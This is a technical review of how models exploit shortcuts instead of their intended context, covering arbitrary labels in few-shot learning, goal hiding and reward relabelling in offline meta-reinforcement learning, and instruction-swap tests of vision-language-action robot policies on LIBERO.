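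*Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotion online, also found that natural labels are useful when they fit the task. It compared natural, reversed and meaningless labels in prompts. In some tests the differences disappeared, but with many categories, natural labels stayed clearly better at every number of examples tried. Meaningless labels force the model to learn the whole mapping from a few examples.

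*When Symbol Names Should Not Matter* (Guan and Bradic, 2026) studies a related problem in which the arbitrary symbols are in the input. A classifier must learn that a string such as AA is "same" and AB is "different", and then apply the rule to symbols it has never seen. If training strings happen to share symbols, the classifier may connect particular symbols with particular answers. With 100 symbols, two random "same" strings share one 1% of the time, and two random "different" strings about 4% of the time. A larger vocabulary makes such overlaps rarer on average, but Guan and Bradic show that the arrangement of the overlaps also matters. Two training sets can use every symbol equally often and still differ in how well the rule carries over to new symbols. The analysis covers models in which only the last layer is trained, so it may not describe full language models.

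*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) tests the effect of diversity on transformers trained on patterns such as ABA and ABB. With too little diversity, the networks fitted the training data but failed on the test data. With vocabularies of 50 or 100 symbols, they generalized, but the abstract mechanism that the study was looking for appeared only after training well past the point where accuracy levelled off. Good accuracy on new examples therefore does not show that a network treats its symbols as interchangeable.

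Developers use the same technique to train models that call software tools. The task context is a list of available functions with descriptions, but a model may guess what a function does from its name. *Hammer* (2024) replaces the names of functions and their parameters with random strings during training, so the model has to rely on the descriptions. *ToolPRM* (2025) masks names in only some of the training examples, for a model that guides the writing of function calls. Average accuracy on a standard benchmark was 85.6% with masking and 84.9% without it, a small gain on a test where the names are informative. Models need to use the descriptions more when the names are uninformative. When *Live API-Bench* (2025) replaced function names with "func" and a number, the agents it tested did slightly worse on one dataset and failed badly on two others. Part of that drop may reflect the loss of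 information that only the names contained, so it is not a precise measure of how much the agents neglected the descriptions.

Language models can also learn arbitrary labels after only ordinary pretraining. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters do this. In the middle layers, about twenty *attention heads*, components that move information between positions in the text, copy the class of each example sentence to the label that follows it. In the upper layers, about ninety heads compare the class of the new sentence with these stored classes and copy the matching label.

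To test this account, they changed one part of a prompt at a time and measured the model's preference for the correct label, in nats. Replacing one example sentence with a sentence of the opposite class, while keeping its label, lowered the preference by 2.87 nats. Using another sentence of the same class changed it by only 0.08 nats. The model was therefore using the pairing of classes and labels, which arbitrary labels are meant to make necessary. When Gao and Gao used meaningful words as labels, the same kinds of heads accounted for the part of the answer that followed the examples, while the words' usual meanings influenced the answer through other parts of the network.

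## Reinforcement learning agents that can infer the task without the intended evidence

Shuffling labels makes few-shot tasks mutually exclusive. In meta-reinforcement learning, a designer can get the same effect by leaving the goal out of the observation, so that the agent has to infer it from the rewards. Finn lists both label shuffling and hiding information as ways to do this.

Hiding the goal works only if nothing else reveals the task. The position of an object may show what the robot is supposed to do with it. When agents learn from recordings, the recorded places and movements may also show which task a recording came from, so a network can identify the task without using the rewards.

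### What the agent can see in Meta-World

*Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a door, closing a drawer or pushing a block. Each observation is a list of 39 numbers that give the position of the gripper and how open it is, the positions and orientations of up to two objects, the same measurements from the previous step, and the coordinates of the goal. To hide the goal, the experimenter replaces its coordinates with zeros.

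The simplest test, ML1, uses one kind of task, such as pushing an object to a target. The agent trains on 50 random arrangements of object and target and is tested on 50 new ones. Yu and colleagues hide the target, so the agent has to find it from the rewards. In ML10 and ML45, the agent trains on 10 or 45 kinds of task and is then tested on five new kinds. It gets no task label, so it has to identify the task from experience.

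Papers differ on whether the agent sees the goal coordinates in ML10 and ML45, which changes what it has to learn from its trials. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas et al., 2025), a standardized version of the benchmark, describes the goal as visible in multi-task learning and zeroed out in meta-reinforcement learning. *METTA* (Najar, Hasani et al., 2026) hides the goal in ML1 but includes it in ML10 and ML45.

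| Test | Goal coordinates | What the trials have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| ML1 | Hidden | The target position |
| ML1 | Visible | Nothing |
| ML10 and ML45 | Hidden | The kind of task and the target position |
| ML10 and ML45 | Visible | The kind of task, unless the objects reveal it |

If every door stood in one place and every drawer in another, a network could memorize which location means "door". Yu and colleagues therefore randomize the positions, so that closing a drawer and pushing a block can look almost the same. Some clues remain, because in tasks with only one object, the entries for the second object are all zero. If five of ten equally likely kinds of task had a second object, those entries alone would supply 1 of the roughly 3.3 bits (log₂ 10) needed to identify the task. Camera images would reveal much more, and Yu and colleagues warn that if an image shows which task it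 is, meta-learning algorithms will memorize the training tasks instead of learning to adapt.

In their ML10 experiments, RL² succeeded in 86.9% of attempts on the training tasks and 35.8% on the new ones, while MAML succeeded in 44.4% and 31.6%. RL²'s large gap could be due to task memorization, but a new kind of task also requires new movements, so learner overfitting could produce the same gap. The scale of the rewards also matters. McLean and colleagues found that RL² did much worse with an older set of reward functions, which gave about 1,200 per step for success at one task, than with a newer set, which gives at most 10. They suspect that the agent had trouble with large, unnormalized rewards in its input. An agent can therefore fail to use its evidence even if it hasn't memorized the tasks.

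A better check is to compare the first episode of a task with later ones, much as pre-update accuracy does for MAML. If an agent succeeds at once on its training tasks and does not improve in later episodes, the observation probably reveals the task. The check is imperfect because an agent with memory can also learn from rewards within its first episode. An agent without memory is a cleaner control, and Hwang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) include one among their baselines in *MATE*. However, they test ML10 only on new arrangements of the ten training tasks, so recognizing those tasks by sight would not hurt an agent's performance.

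Najar and colleagues test their agents on new kinds of task and report success rates above 50% on both ML10 and ML45. Their agents could see the goal, so these results cannot be compared with those of agents that had to find it.

### Recordings that give the task away

Hiding the goal may not be enough when an agent learns *offline*, from a fixed set of recordings. In *Multi-task Batch Reinforcement Learning with Metric Learning*, Li, Vuong and colleagues (2019) studied agents with two parts. A task-inference network converts a sample of recorded steps, called the task context, into a code z. Each step contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state. A policy then chooses actions based on the current state and z.

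In one example, an agent starts at the centre of a plane and has to reach one of two goals. The recordings for each task cover the area around the route to that task's goal, and the two areas do not overlap. The task-inference network can therefore learn to identify the task from the area where the steps occur. This rule is always right on the recordings and does not use the rewards.

At test time, the agent does not know its task, so it begins by moving at random. Suppose the task is to reach goal 1, but the random steps happen to be mostly in the area that the network associates with goal 2. The rewards would be enough to rule out goal 2, but the network has learned to infer the task from the agent's location, so it picks goal 2 and the agent walks to the wrong goal.

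This is the same inequality as for goals and actions, applied to the task-inference network. If M is the task, and s, a and r are the states, actions and rewards in the sample, then

I(M; r | s, a) ≤ H(M | s, a)

When the states and actions identify the task, the right side is zero, so the rewards add nothing on the training data.

Partial overlap between the recordings does little to hide the task when each sample contains many steps. Suppose half of each task's steps come from an area that both tasks visit equally often. A single step then leaves the task uncertain half of the time. But Li and colleagues used samples of 64 steps. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 64 come from the shared area is 2⁻⁶⁴, or about 1 in 18 quintillion, so practically every sample would still reveal the task.

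Li and colleagues trained a separate policy for each task with BCQ, an offline method that keeps close to the recorded actions. They then trained a single network to imitate all of these policies, with z indicating which one to imitate. They noticed the problem because the combined policy did badly, even on the training tasks, although the separate policies performed well and the imitation error was low. In one set of tasks, a simulated robot had to run as fast as possible in a target direction, but it often ran in the wrong direction.

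The agent fails even on its training tasks, whereas a network that has memorized its tasks in the few-shot experiments still does well on them. The few-shot network sees the same kind of query during and after training, but the agent has the recordings that identify the task only during training. Once it collects its own sample, the clue is missing or misleading, whether or not the task is new. Like the transformers that Singh and colleagues studied, the agent's network uses part of its context, but not the part it would need for a new task.

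### Relabelling the rewards

The remedy is to create samples with the same states and actions but different rewards, so that only the rewards can separate the tasks. It has four steps:

1. For each training task i, train a model R̂ᵢ that predicts the reward for any state and action, using the recordings of that task.
2. Take a sample cⱼ from another task j and replace its rewards with the predictions of R̂ᵢ. Call the result c_{j→i}. It shows what the steps from task j would have earned in task i.
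3. Feed the original and relabelled samples to the task-inference network, q, and penalize it if it does not assign c_{j→i} to task i.
4. Add this penalty to the imitation error and train on both together.

In the two-goal example, the relabelled sample contains steps near goal 2 with the rewards they would earn if goal 1 were the target. The network has to assign these steps to task 1 and the same steps with their original rewards to task 2, so it can no longer infer the task from location alone.

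The penalty in step 3 is a *triplet loss*, a function of three samples that researchers also use to train face and person recognition. For each pair of tasks, it is

max(0, d(q(c_{j→i}), q(cᵢ)) − d(q(c_{j→i}), q(cⱼ)) + m)

where d measures how far apart two of the network's outputs are. The outputs are probability distributions over z, so Li and colleagues use the KL divergence for d. The loss falls when the relabelled sample's output moves towards that of task i and away from that of task j. It reaches zero once the second distance exceeds the first by the margin m, which they set to 2.

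A network that ignores rewards cannot make this loss small. It gives c_{j→i} and cⱼ the same output because their states and actions are identical, so the second distance is zero. The loss is then 2 plus the distance between the outputs for the two tasks, so it grows as the network gets better at separating the tasks by location.

The reward model R̂ᵢ is the weak point because it has to predict rewards in places where task i has few or no recordings. This lack of overlap between tasks' recordings caused the original problem. Li and colleagues train 20 models for each task, average their predictions, and discard any step on which the models disagree too much. They argue that the predictions do not need to be right everywhere, as long as enough steps remain to make the network use the rewards. In a maze task, using the true rewards instead of the predicted ones improved results only slightly.

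All of their tasks gave frequent, graded rewards, which they list as a limitation. If the agent were rewarded only at the goal, steps near goal 2 would get zero reward under both goal 1 and a third goal elsewhere. The relabelled samples for goal 1 and the third goal would be identical, so the network could learn only that the goal is not nearby.

### Tests and ablations

Li and colleagues tested the method on six families of tasks with simulated bodies. In some, the agent had to run in a target direction or at a target speed. In others, it had to reach a location. The observations did not include the target. In one family, the physical properties of a walking robot changed from task to task but the rewards did not, so the method relabels the next states instead of the rewards. Most families had 10 training tasks, and all had 8 test tasks.

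In all six task families, the method earned higher average rewards on new tasks than the two main alternatives. One alternative was an offline version of PEARL, a meta-reinforcement learning method that also infers a task code from experience. The other, Contextual BCQ, added a task-inference network to BCQ without relabelling. The comparison uses each method's best result during training, so it does not show whether performance lasted. Contextual BCQ, for instance, got worse with further training on the humanoid tasks.

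Li and colleagues first had to fix one of the benchmarks, a test with a humanoid robot. Each task in the standard version is a running direction, but the robot also earns 5 points per step for staying upright, and speed counts for little. A policy trained on a single direction scored 993 on unseen directions, while policies trained separately for each direction averaged 988. An agent could score well by standing still, so it had no reason to infer its task. When Li and colleagues made speed count five times as much, the robots ran and the direction mattered. High scores on the original test therefore don't show whether an agent can infer a task from its rewards.

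Li and colleagues removed the relabelling, the triplet loss, or both to find out which part of the method mattered. Without relabelling, the triplet loss compared only original samples and concentrated on those that were hardest for the network to distinguish. Without the triplet loss, the network received the relabelled steps as extra input but was not penalised for ignoring their rewards. The full method did better than the reduced versions except on the walking robot, where it did no better than the version with neither part. The researchers conclude that its gain over alternative methods on that robot came from imitating the separate policies.

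That exception limits what the experiments show about dynamics. The direction and goal tasks support the claim that relabelling rewards forces a network to use the rewards. For tasks that differ in physics, the ablation gives no evidence that relabelling the next states helped. Either the network already used the next states, or the recordings overlapped enough that the problem did not arise.

The trained policy also sped up further learning. On new humanoid tasks, Li and colleagues needed about 85,000 interaction steps of continued training to reach good performance, compared with 350,000 from random starting weights. Because the new policy first imitated the old one, much of this saving may come from having already learned to run rather than from inferring the direction.

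### Why the error can correct itself online

The same kind of task-inference network had worked in earlier studies, and Li and colleagues explain why with three cases.

Each Atari game has a distinctive screen, so a network can identify the game from the image alone. This is appropriate because the network plays the same games after training.

In simulated robots that learn *online*, by collecting their own data, the error tends to correct itself. If an agent on task 1 wrongly infers task 2 and walks to goal 2, its steps there and their low rewards become part of the data for task 1. The data for both tasks now includes the area around goal 2, where only the rewards distinguish the tasks. Each time the agent makes this mistake, it adds training examples that the location rule gets wrong.

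PEARL usually samples the context from recently collected data, which strengthens this effect. After a series of wrong guesses, nearly all of task 1's recent steps may lie near goal 2, so whole samples from the two tasks look alike except for their rewards. Overlap in single steps would not be enough, as the 64-step example shows. Even a well-trained agent still produces some overlap, because it does not know the task at the start of a trial and has to explore the same way whatever the goal is.

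An agent trained offline can make the same mistake after training, but the recordings it learns from never include that mistake. More training on the same data only strengthens the location rule.

Li and colleagues base their argument for this contrast on how the data are collected. They did not test it by training the same agent both online and offline. The argument also covers only errors the agent makes on the training tasks. If the observation includes the goal, an online agent can solve every training task without using its trials, so it makes no mistakes that could generate corrective data. Collecting data online can therefore fix a misleading link between location and task, but it does not help a robot that is told its goal, as in Finn's example.

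### Offline learning since then

Researchers still treat the offline problem as unsolved. In *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the same mismatch between the recordings and the agent's own exploration. They warn that the agent can overfit to the behavior of the policies that made the recordings, especially when rewards are rare.

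They split the information that the task code z carries about the recorded steps into two parts:

I(z; s, a, r, s′) = I(z; r, s′ | s, a) + I(z; s, a)

The first term on the right is what z captures about the rewards and next states, given the states and actions. It reflects how the task works. The second is what z captures about the states the recording policy visited and the actions it took. Qian and colleagues want the first to be large and the second small. They train a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen next from what has happened so far, and derive z from its summary of the recorded steps. To predict well, the model has to capture how the task responds to an action. They report better results than earlier methods on new tasks and with rare rewards.

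The prediction objective alone does not rule out the location rule. If the states and actions already identify the training task, a network can store how each task behaves, use location to look up the right one, and predict the rewards correctly. For a code that records only the task's identity, the first term is at most H(M | s, a), which is zero on such data. The objective can rule out the location rule only if the recordings overlap somewhat, and Li and colleagues' relabelling creates this overlap.

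Qian and colleagues add a second loss that pulls together the codes of samples from the same task and pushes apart those from different tasks. This loss has the same weakness as Pan and colleagues' distance term for few-shot learning. Recordings from different places are easy to tell apart by place, so their codes can be far apart without containing anything about the rewards. Pulling together the codes from one task is more useful when the samples come from several policies, because the network then has to find something those policies have in common.

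Whether a test of an offline agent reveals the error depends on how the data for the new task is collected. In the setting of *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Flow-Based Task Inference* (2026), each training task has recordings from its own policy, and for a new task the agent infers z from a small dataset before it starts to act. If a policy that already knows the new task recorded that dataset, its route still leads towards the goal, so a network that infers the task from location may do well. The same network may fail if the agent has to collect the data itself.

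In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) also say that learning from a fixed dataset makes meta-reinforcement learning harder, and attribute this to an extreme mismatch between the recordings and what the agent later encounters. One of their experiments helps separate the effect of a fixed dataset from the effect of task-specific recordings. The agent moves around a 9-by-9 grid in which every cell has its own reward, and has six episodes to find the best cell and stay there. The recordings come from a policy that moves randomly, so the recorded routes give no clue to which cell is best.

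With this clue removed, the agents still needed to train on many different reward functions before they could handle new ones. Random recordings therefore remove the shortcut but are not enough for an agent to learn to interpret unfamiliar rewards, just as shuffled labels do not prevent learner overfitting. Random movement is also a poor way to record harder tasks. A robot arm moving at random will rarely open a door, so its recordings contain few of the rewards the agent is supposed to learn from.

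### Agents that learn from attempts in their context

*In-context reinforcement learning* trains a transformer on recordings of many tasks, in the hope that it will later improve at a new task by reading its own earlier attempts, without any change to its weights. In *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer*, Schmied, Paischer and colleagues (2024) built such an agent with an external memory, from which it retrieves past experience similar to its current situation. They tested it on both hidden and visible tasks.

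In one experiment, the agent moves through an empty room to an invisible goal and sees only its own coordinates. After training on 80 goals, it had 40 attempts at each of 20 new goals. Its rewards rose from attempt to attempt and came close to the maximum in the smallest room. The same transformer without the retrieval memory did not improve.

They then trained on 45 Meta-World tasks and tested on the other five. The agent with memory scored higher on the new tasks than the comparison methods, but none of them improved over repeated attempts. The same happened with a second set of simulated robots and with video games. Schmied and colleagues note that researchers had mostly tested offline in-context agents in environments like the dark room, which an agent can solve only by using its context. The other environments that Schmied and colleagues used were fully observable.

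Task memorization would produce this pattern. But the environments also differ in difficulty, and Schmied and colleagues suggest that 45 tasks may be too few for complex environments. A cleaner test would be to train the same agent on the same robot tasks twice, with the goal hidden in one run and visible in the other.

The training objective may add a second problem, closer to the one that Li and colleagues found. These agents learn to predict the next recorded action, which does not teach them whether an action was good. If the recordings in its context come from a policy that was already heading for the goal, an agent can predict the next action by continuing in the same direction, whatever the rewards. After training, the context holds the agent's own attempts, and continuing in the direction of a failed attempt repeats the failure. Schmied and colleagues saw agents repeat poor actions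 and copy from their context, but their agent also avoided routes that had earned little, so it did not ignore rewards altogether. They suggest training a second network to estimate how much reward an action will lead to, and point out that agents trained online have adapted better.

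## Robot policies that follow the scene instead of the instruction

Vision-language-action models can also infer their task from the camera image instead of the instruction, because the image often implies the instruction. Researchers have tested whether current models use their instructions by removing, garbling and swapping the instructions.

Most of these tests use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which models learn to control a robot arm from demonstrations. It has four commonly used sets of ten tasks:

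- In LIBERO-Spatial, the goal is always the same and only the objects' starting positions differ.
- In LIBERO-Object, the robot puts a different grocery item in a basket in each task, and each item comes with its own arrangement of other objects.
- In LIBERO-Long, the tasks are longer and have several stages.
- In LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks take place in the same scene.

An image therefore largely gives the task away in every set except LIBERO-Goal.

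### Policies trained without instructions

*LangForce* compares a model trained on camera images alone with the same architecture trained on images and instructions. The table gives their success rates.

| Test | Images and instructions | Images only |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO-Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 47.8% | 44.7% |
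| SimplerEnv, 4 tasks | 55.2% | near 0% |

On LIBERO-Goal, the policy without instructions succeeded at most 10% of the time, no better than a policy that always did the same one of the ten tasks. On the other three LIBERO sets, removing the instructions lowered the success rate by at most 7.6 percentage points.

The paper also tries to measure the uncertainty about the instruction on LIBERO-Goal by testing how well the trained model predicts the instruction from the image. The result was 8.51 nats per token (a word or piece of a word). But with ten equally likely instructions, the uncertainty is only ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, for the whole sentence. The figure mostly reflects how poorly the model predicts text after robot training, so it is a poor measure of the uncertainty in the data.

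On RoboCasa, a simulated benchmark in which a humanoid robot moves objects around a tabletop, average success is similar with and without instructions, but results on individual tasks differ widely. Without instructions, success at moving an object from a plate to a bowl fell from 60% to 26%, while success at putting a bottle in a cabinet rose from 46% to 70%. Each figure comes from only 50 attempts, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop of 34 points, so the instruction seems to matter in some of these tasks.

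For SimplerEnv, the models were trained on recordings of real robots and tested in simulated scenes that looked different. *LangForce* treats the near-zero score of the model trained without instructions as the key evidence that visual shortcuts fail outside the training data. But the model trained with instructions scored 55.2% in the same scenes, so it must have gained something from the instructions. The result shows how much performance drops when a model is trained without instructions, but it is a poor example of a model that is given instructions and ignores them.

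The same caution applies to the LIBERO results. If a policy trained without instructions scores well, then instructions aren't necessary for a high score. But a policy trained with instructions may still have learned to rely on them, even where the image would have been enough.

### Removing the instruction after training

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, took three models trained with instructions and removed the instructions only at test time. The models were OpenVLA-OFT, a policy built on an open vision-language-action model, and π0 and π0.5, both from the company Physical Intelligence. The table gives success rates with and without the instruction.

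| Model | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6% → 83.2% | 98.4% → 98.2% | 94.5% → 85.0% | 97.9% → 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 98.8% → 68.2% | 98.2% → 56.6% | 92.4% → 71.6% | 98.0% → 10.2% |
| π0 | 96.8% → 28.0% | 98.8% → 26.8% | 85.2% → 15.6% | 95.8% → 3.4% |

A robot policy's success rate without its instruction is the closest robotic counterpart to pre-update accuracy. On LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA-OFT does as well without the instruction as with it. π0's success rate falls by almost three quarters, even though the image-only policy in *LangForce* shows that the instruction is unnecessary there.

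π0's drop does not prove that it understood the instruction, since an empty prompt is an unusual input that could disrupt the policy in other ways. *Measuring Language Transfer in Robot Policies* (2026) uses a different control, in which the policy receives its instruction in a language that it demonstrably does not follow. The input is then still a sentence, but the policy cannot get the task from it.

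Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested the effects of an instruction's form and content separately. On LIBERO-Object, π0.5 succeeded in 98.2% of attempts with the original instructions, 96.6% when they replaced the object names with random nouns such as "volcano" and "umbrella", and 64.9% when they replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence. The policy evidently depended on the instruction resembling a familiar command, but hardly on which object it named. A drop in success after removing an instruction can therefore overstate how much a policy uses the instruction's meaning.

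### Keeping the scene and swapping the instruction

A more direct test is to instruct the robot to do a different task that it could do in the same scene. If the policy still carries out the scene's usual task, we know that it can act competently but did not follow the new instruction.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, ran 21,350 episodes with OpenVLA-OFT, including control runs with matching instructions, garbled instructions and blurred cameras. In the instruction-swap episodes, they started the robot in one task's scene and gave it the instruction for another task that was possible there. They then checked which task's goal conditions the robot met first.

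On LIBERO-Goal, the robot completed the instructed task in 97% of the episodes with swapped instructions. When the prompt was gibberish or empty, it did a single default task, such as turning on the stove. On LIBERO-Object, it completed the instructed task in 0 to 1% of episodes and the scene's original task in 97 to 100%. A single policy trained on all four sets followed 98% of the swapped instructions on LIBERO-Goal and none on LIBERO-Object, so the same weights can follow instructions in one kind of scene and ignore them in another.

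Swapping instructions is a harder test on LIBERO-Object than on LIBERO-Goal. All ten LIBERO-Goal instructions occur in the same scene in training, so a swap there gives the policy a familiar combination. On LIBERO-Object, a swap pairs a familiar instruction with a scene in which the policy has never received it. The 97% on LIBERO-Goal therefore shows that the policy uses its instruction, but not that it can apply one in a new scene. Unfamiliarity alone also can't explain the failure on LIBERO-Object, because the robot completed the scene's original task instead of trying the new one and failing.

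Xie and Alanwar repeated the swaps with π0.5 in another 5,400 episodes. On LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 again followed 97% of the original instructions. On LIBERO-Object, however, it completed the instructed task in 28% of episodes, the scene's task in 30%, and neither in 42%. Not every model, therefore, learns to ignore redundant instructions, and Xie and Alanwar attribute the difference to how the models were trained.

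They also tried to create the shortcut deliberately by training OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Goal with a small colored square in the corner of every main-camera image, a different color for each of the ten tasks. The square made the instruction redundant, so by the information bound, a policy could have ignored the instruction and still fit the training data almost as well. But when the square and the instruction indicated different tasks, the policy followed the instruction in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for a control trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, the policy trained with squares completed the task indicated by the square in only 7 to 8% of episodes.

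The policy had not learned to use the square after 15,005 training steps. Xie and Alanwar argue that the base model already knew how to use language, so the instruction reduced the training error before the square could become useful. That fits the earlier point that memorization depends on how hard memorizing is compared with using the context. It also suggests that a policy will learn to ignore a redundant instruction only if the alternative cue is easy to learn. An arrangement of groceries may be easier for a pretrained vision system to use than an arbitrary color code, though the experiment tested only one kind of tag and one training recipe.

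Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF, a larger set of swaps with 50 alternative tasks in LIBERO scenes. OpenVLA-OFT completed the requested task in 0.4% of attempts and the scene's original task in 78.6%. For π0.5, the figures were 13.2% and 60.9%. Some requests involved objects that were only in the background during training or were entirely new, so not all of the failures came from ignoring the instruction.

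One of their controls shows more clearly how the familiar task interferes with following the request. They removed the original task's object from some of the scenes and repeated the same requests, and the models could then carry out many of them. Averaged over three models, the share of attempts in which the gripper touched the requested object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and task success rose from 20% to 40%.

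The problem also appears outside LIBERO, in the simulator VLABench. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) tested a fine-tuned policy that had to put a named fruit on a plate. When the instruction named a different fruit in the scene, the policy still reached for the original one in all 10 episodes. When the instruction stayed the same but the target and another object swapped positions, the policy grasped the target in only 3 of 18 episodes. The samples are small, and the position test is ambiguous, because a robot that goes to the old location might be following the familiar scene or might be following the instruction to where the named object used to be.

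*LA4VLA* (2026) reverses the swap by keeping the instruction fixed and removing or replacing the image. In a full task, the movement should depend on the image, because the robot has to see where things are. The test therefore uses short commands, such as moving an object to the left, for which the words alone determine the direction. If the direction changes with the image, the policy is relying on a visual cue instead of the instruction.

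### Encoded but weak in its effect on action

A policy that fails a swap may have lost the instruction somewhere in the network, or it may have kept the instruction but not acted on it. Jiang and colleagues investigated which happens in π0.5, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 and two *world-action models*, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which learn to predict video as well as actions.

They first replaced the target in each LIBERO-Object instruction with another object in the scene. All four models mostly reached for the original target. The table shows how often each model made a committed attempt to reach either object.

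| Setting | Model | Newly requested object | Original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| LIBERO-Object | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| LIBERO-Object | FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LIBERO-Object | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% |

Training to predict video did not solve the problem, and the failure also occurred on physical robots.

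Next, they trained *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers, to identify the newly requested object from a network's internal activity. In π0.5 and GR00T, the probes did this almost perfectly both before and after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning had not completely erased the information. The probes are a weak test of understanding, though, because they use the activity at the positions of the instruction's words, where the object's name enters the network.

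Jiang and colleagues also converted the activity at the models' intermediate layers into predicted movements, and compared the predictions for changed instructions with those for the original. An unrelated sentence generally changed the predictions most, followed by the name of another visible object. The instruction therefore had some effect on the computation, but usually not enough to send the arm to a different object.

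They estimated the size of that effect by measuring how much each type of input contributed to the part of the network that generates actions. In π0.5, the instruction contributed 25.6 to 27.9% of the total on LIBERO, 9.7% on the real robot and about 1.7% on RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots. Images or the robot's own state contributed more.

The instruction's small share cannot explain the failures by itself. That share hardly varies across the LIBERO suites, yet Xie and Alanwar found that π0.5 followed 97% of swapped instructions on LIBERO-Goal and 28% on LIBERO-Object. An instruction also needs to supply far less information than an image, because it only has to select one of a few tasks, while the image has to guide every movement.

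Fine-tuning also changed the models' internal representations. In π0.5 before fine-tuning, the internal activity for different instructions grouped by the object they named. Afterwards, activity in the middle layers grouped mainly by scene, although the object's name could still be read from it. One would expect this if training had rewarded the model for recognizing scenes. Jiang and colleagues note that none of these measurements establishes what causes the failure, because they did not test whether altering the activity would correct the robot's choice.

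### Recalling where an object used to be

Some models fail even though the instruction controls where they go. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared six models on five LIBERO-Object tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. When they swapped the positions of the requested object and another one, five of the models went to the requested object's old location in 796 of 800 episodes and never to the object itself.

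The robot may have gone to the old location because it always went there in this scene, or because it always went there after this instruction. To distinguish these explanations, Zhang and colleagues left the scene unchanged and requested another object. Suppose the scene belongs to the soup task and the new instruction asks for butter. A policy that follows the scene goes to the soup, while one that finds the butter in the image goes to the butter. A policy that has stored a location for each instruction goes to where the butter stood in the butter demonstrations, regardless of what is there now.

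The table shows how often each model's gripper first closed at each place.

| Model | Episodes | Scene's original target | Requested object's training location | Requested object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA did not respond to the change of instruction, and SmolVLA mostly did not. The three π models did respond to the change, but they used the words to recall a location instead of finding the object in view. Success rates alone would not have distinguished these behaviors, because every model almost always failed.

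The finding also makes earlier swap tests harder to interpret. Each LIBERO-Object task places its target at one of only two fixed locations. If the original object and the newly requested one share a training location, a robot that recalls the location picks up the original object and appears to have ignored the instruction. This could account for some of the cases in which Jiang and colleagues' π0.5 model went to the original target. It could also contribute to the 42% of episodes in which Xie and Alanwar's version completed neither task.

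In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency with a wider range of changes. They labelled 381 episodes in which they had altered the scene or the instruction for π0.5. In 69%, the robot followed the original task's movements, those of another training task, or a mixture. For example, when asked to put a plate on a cabinet, it could complete the familiar task of putting a bowl there. In 27%, it followed or nearly followed the new requirement, and its movements lost coherent direction in only 4%.

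The robot adjusted when Chen and colleagues shifted a target by 10 cm, so it was not replaying fixed movements. But when they swapped two objects and also shifted them, it followed the wrong object to its shifted position in all nine trials. When Zhang and colleagues moved objects in a LIBERO-Goal test, π0.5 reached all of those moved less than 20 cm but only 24% of those moved more than 30 cm. The policy seems to recall the general destination of a movement, then use vision to correct the last part.

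Chen and colleagues tested whether internal activity determines that destination by replacing π0.5's stored representation of the image and instruction with one from another task. The arm ended nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 episodes, compared with none of the 200 controls, but it never completed the other task. The replacement contained visual information as well as the instruction, so the experiment does not isolate the instruction's effect.

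### Two routes from the instruction to the arm

Zhang and colleagues isolated two ways in which words can affect π0.5's actions. In the *grounding pathway*, the instruction feeds into the network's representation of the image, which then feeds into the part that generates actions. This route can connect the word "butter" to the butter's location in the image. In the *direct pathway*, the instruction feeds into the action generator without going through the image representation.

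They blocked each route in turn and counted how often the gripper first closed on an object they had moved. They excluded cases where the object's new position was also a training location for other tasks, since a memorized location could explain those.

| π0.5 | Reached the moved object, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Both routes open | 29 |
| Grounding pathway blocked | 0 |
| Direct pathway blocked | 64 |
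| Both blocked | 4 |

Blocking the direct pathway more than doubled correct reaches and raised completed tasks from 15 to 81. In the original scenes, 199 of 200 reaches were still correct with the pathway blocked. The two routes give the same result unless an object has moved from its usual place, so training never penalizes the policy for relying on the stored location.

The researchers then strengthened one route and weakened the other while the policy was running. π0.5 generates a movement by repeatedly correcting a random one, and v is the correction at each step. They recomputed v with each route blocked to find that route's contribution, and changed the correction to

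ṽ = v + 5·v_g − v_d

where v_g is the contribution of the grounding pathway and v_d that of the direct pathway. Across all ten LIBERO-Object tasks with moved objects, task success rose from 16.6% to 40.8% without further training. For milk, correct reaches rose from 0 to 46 out of 50. In these cases, the policy already had the necessary skills and a usable signal of where the object was.

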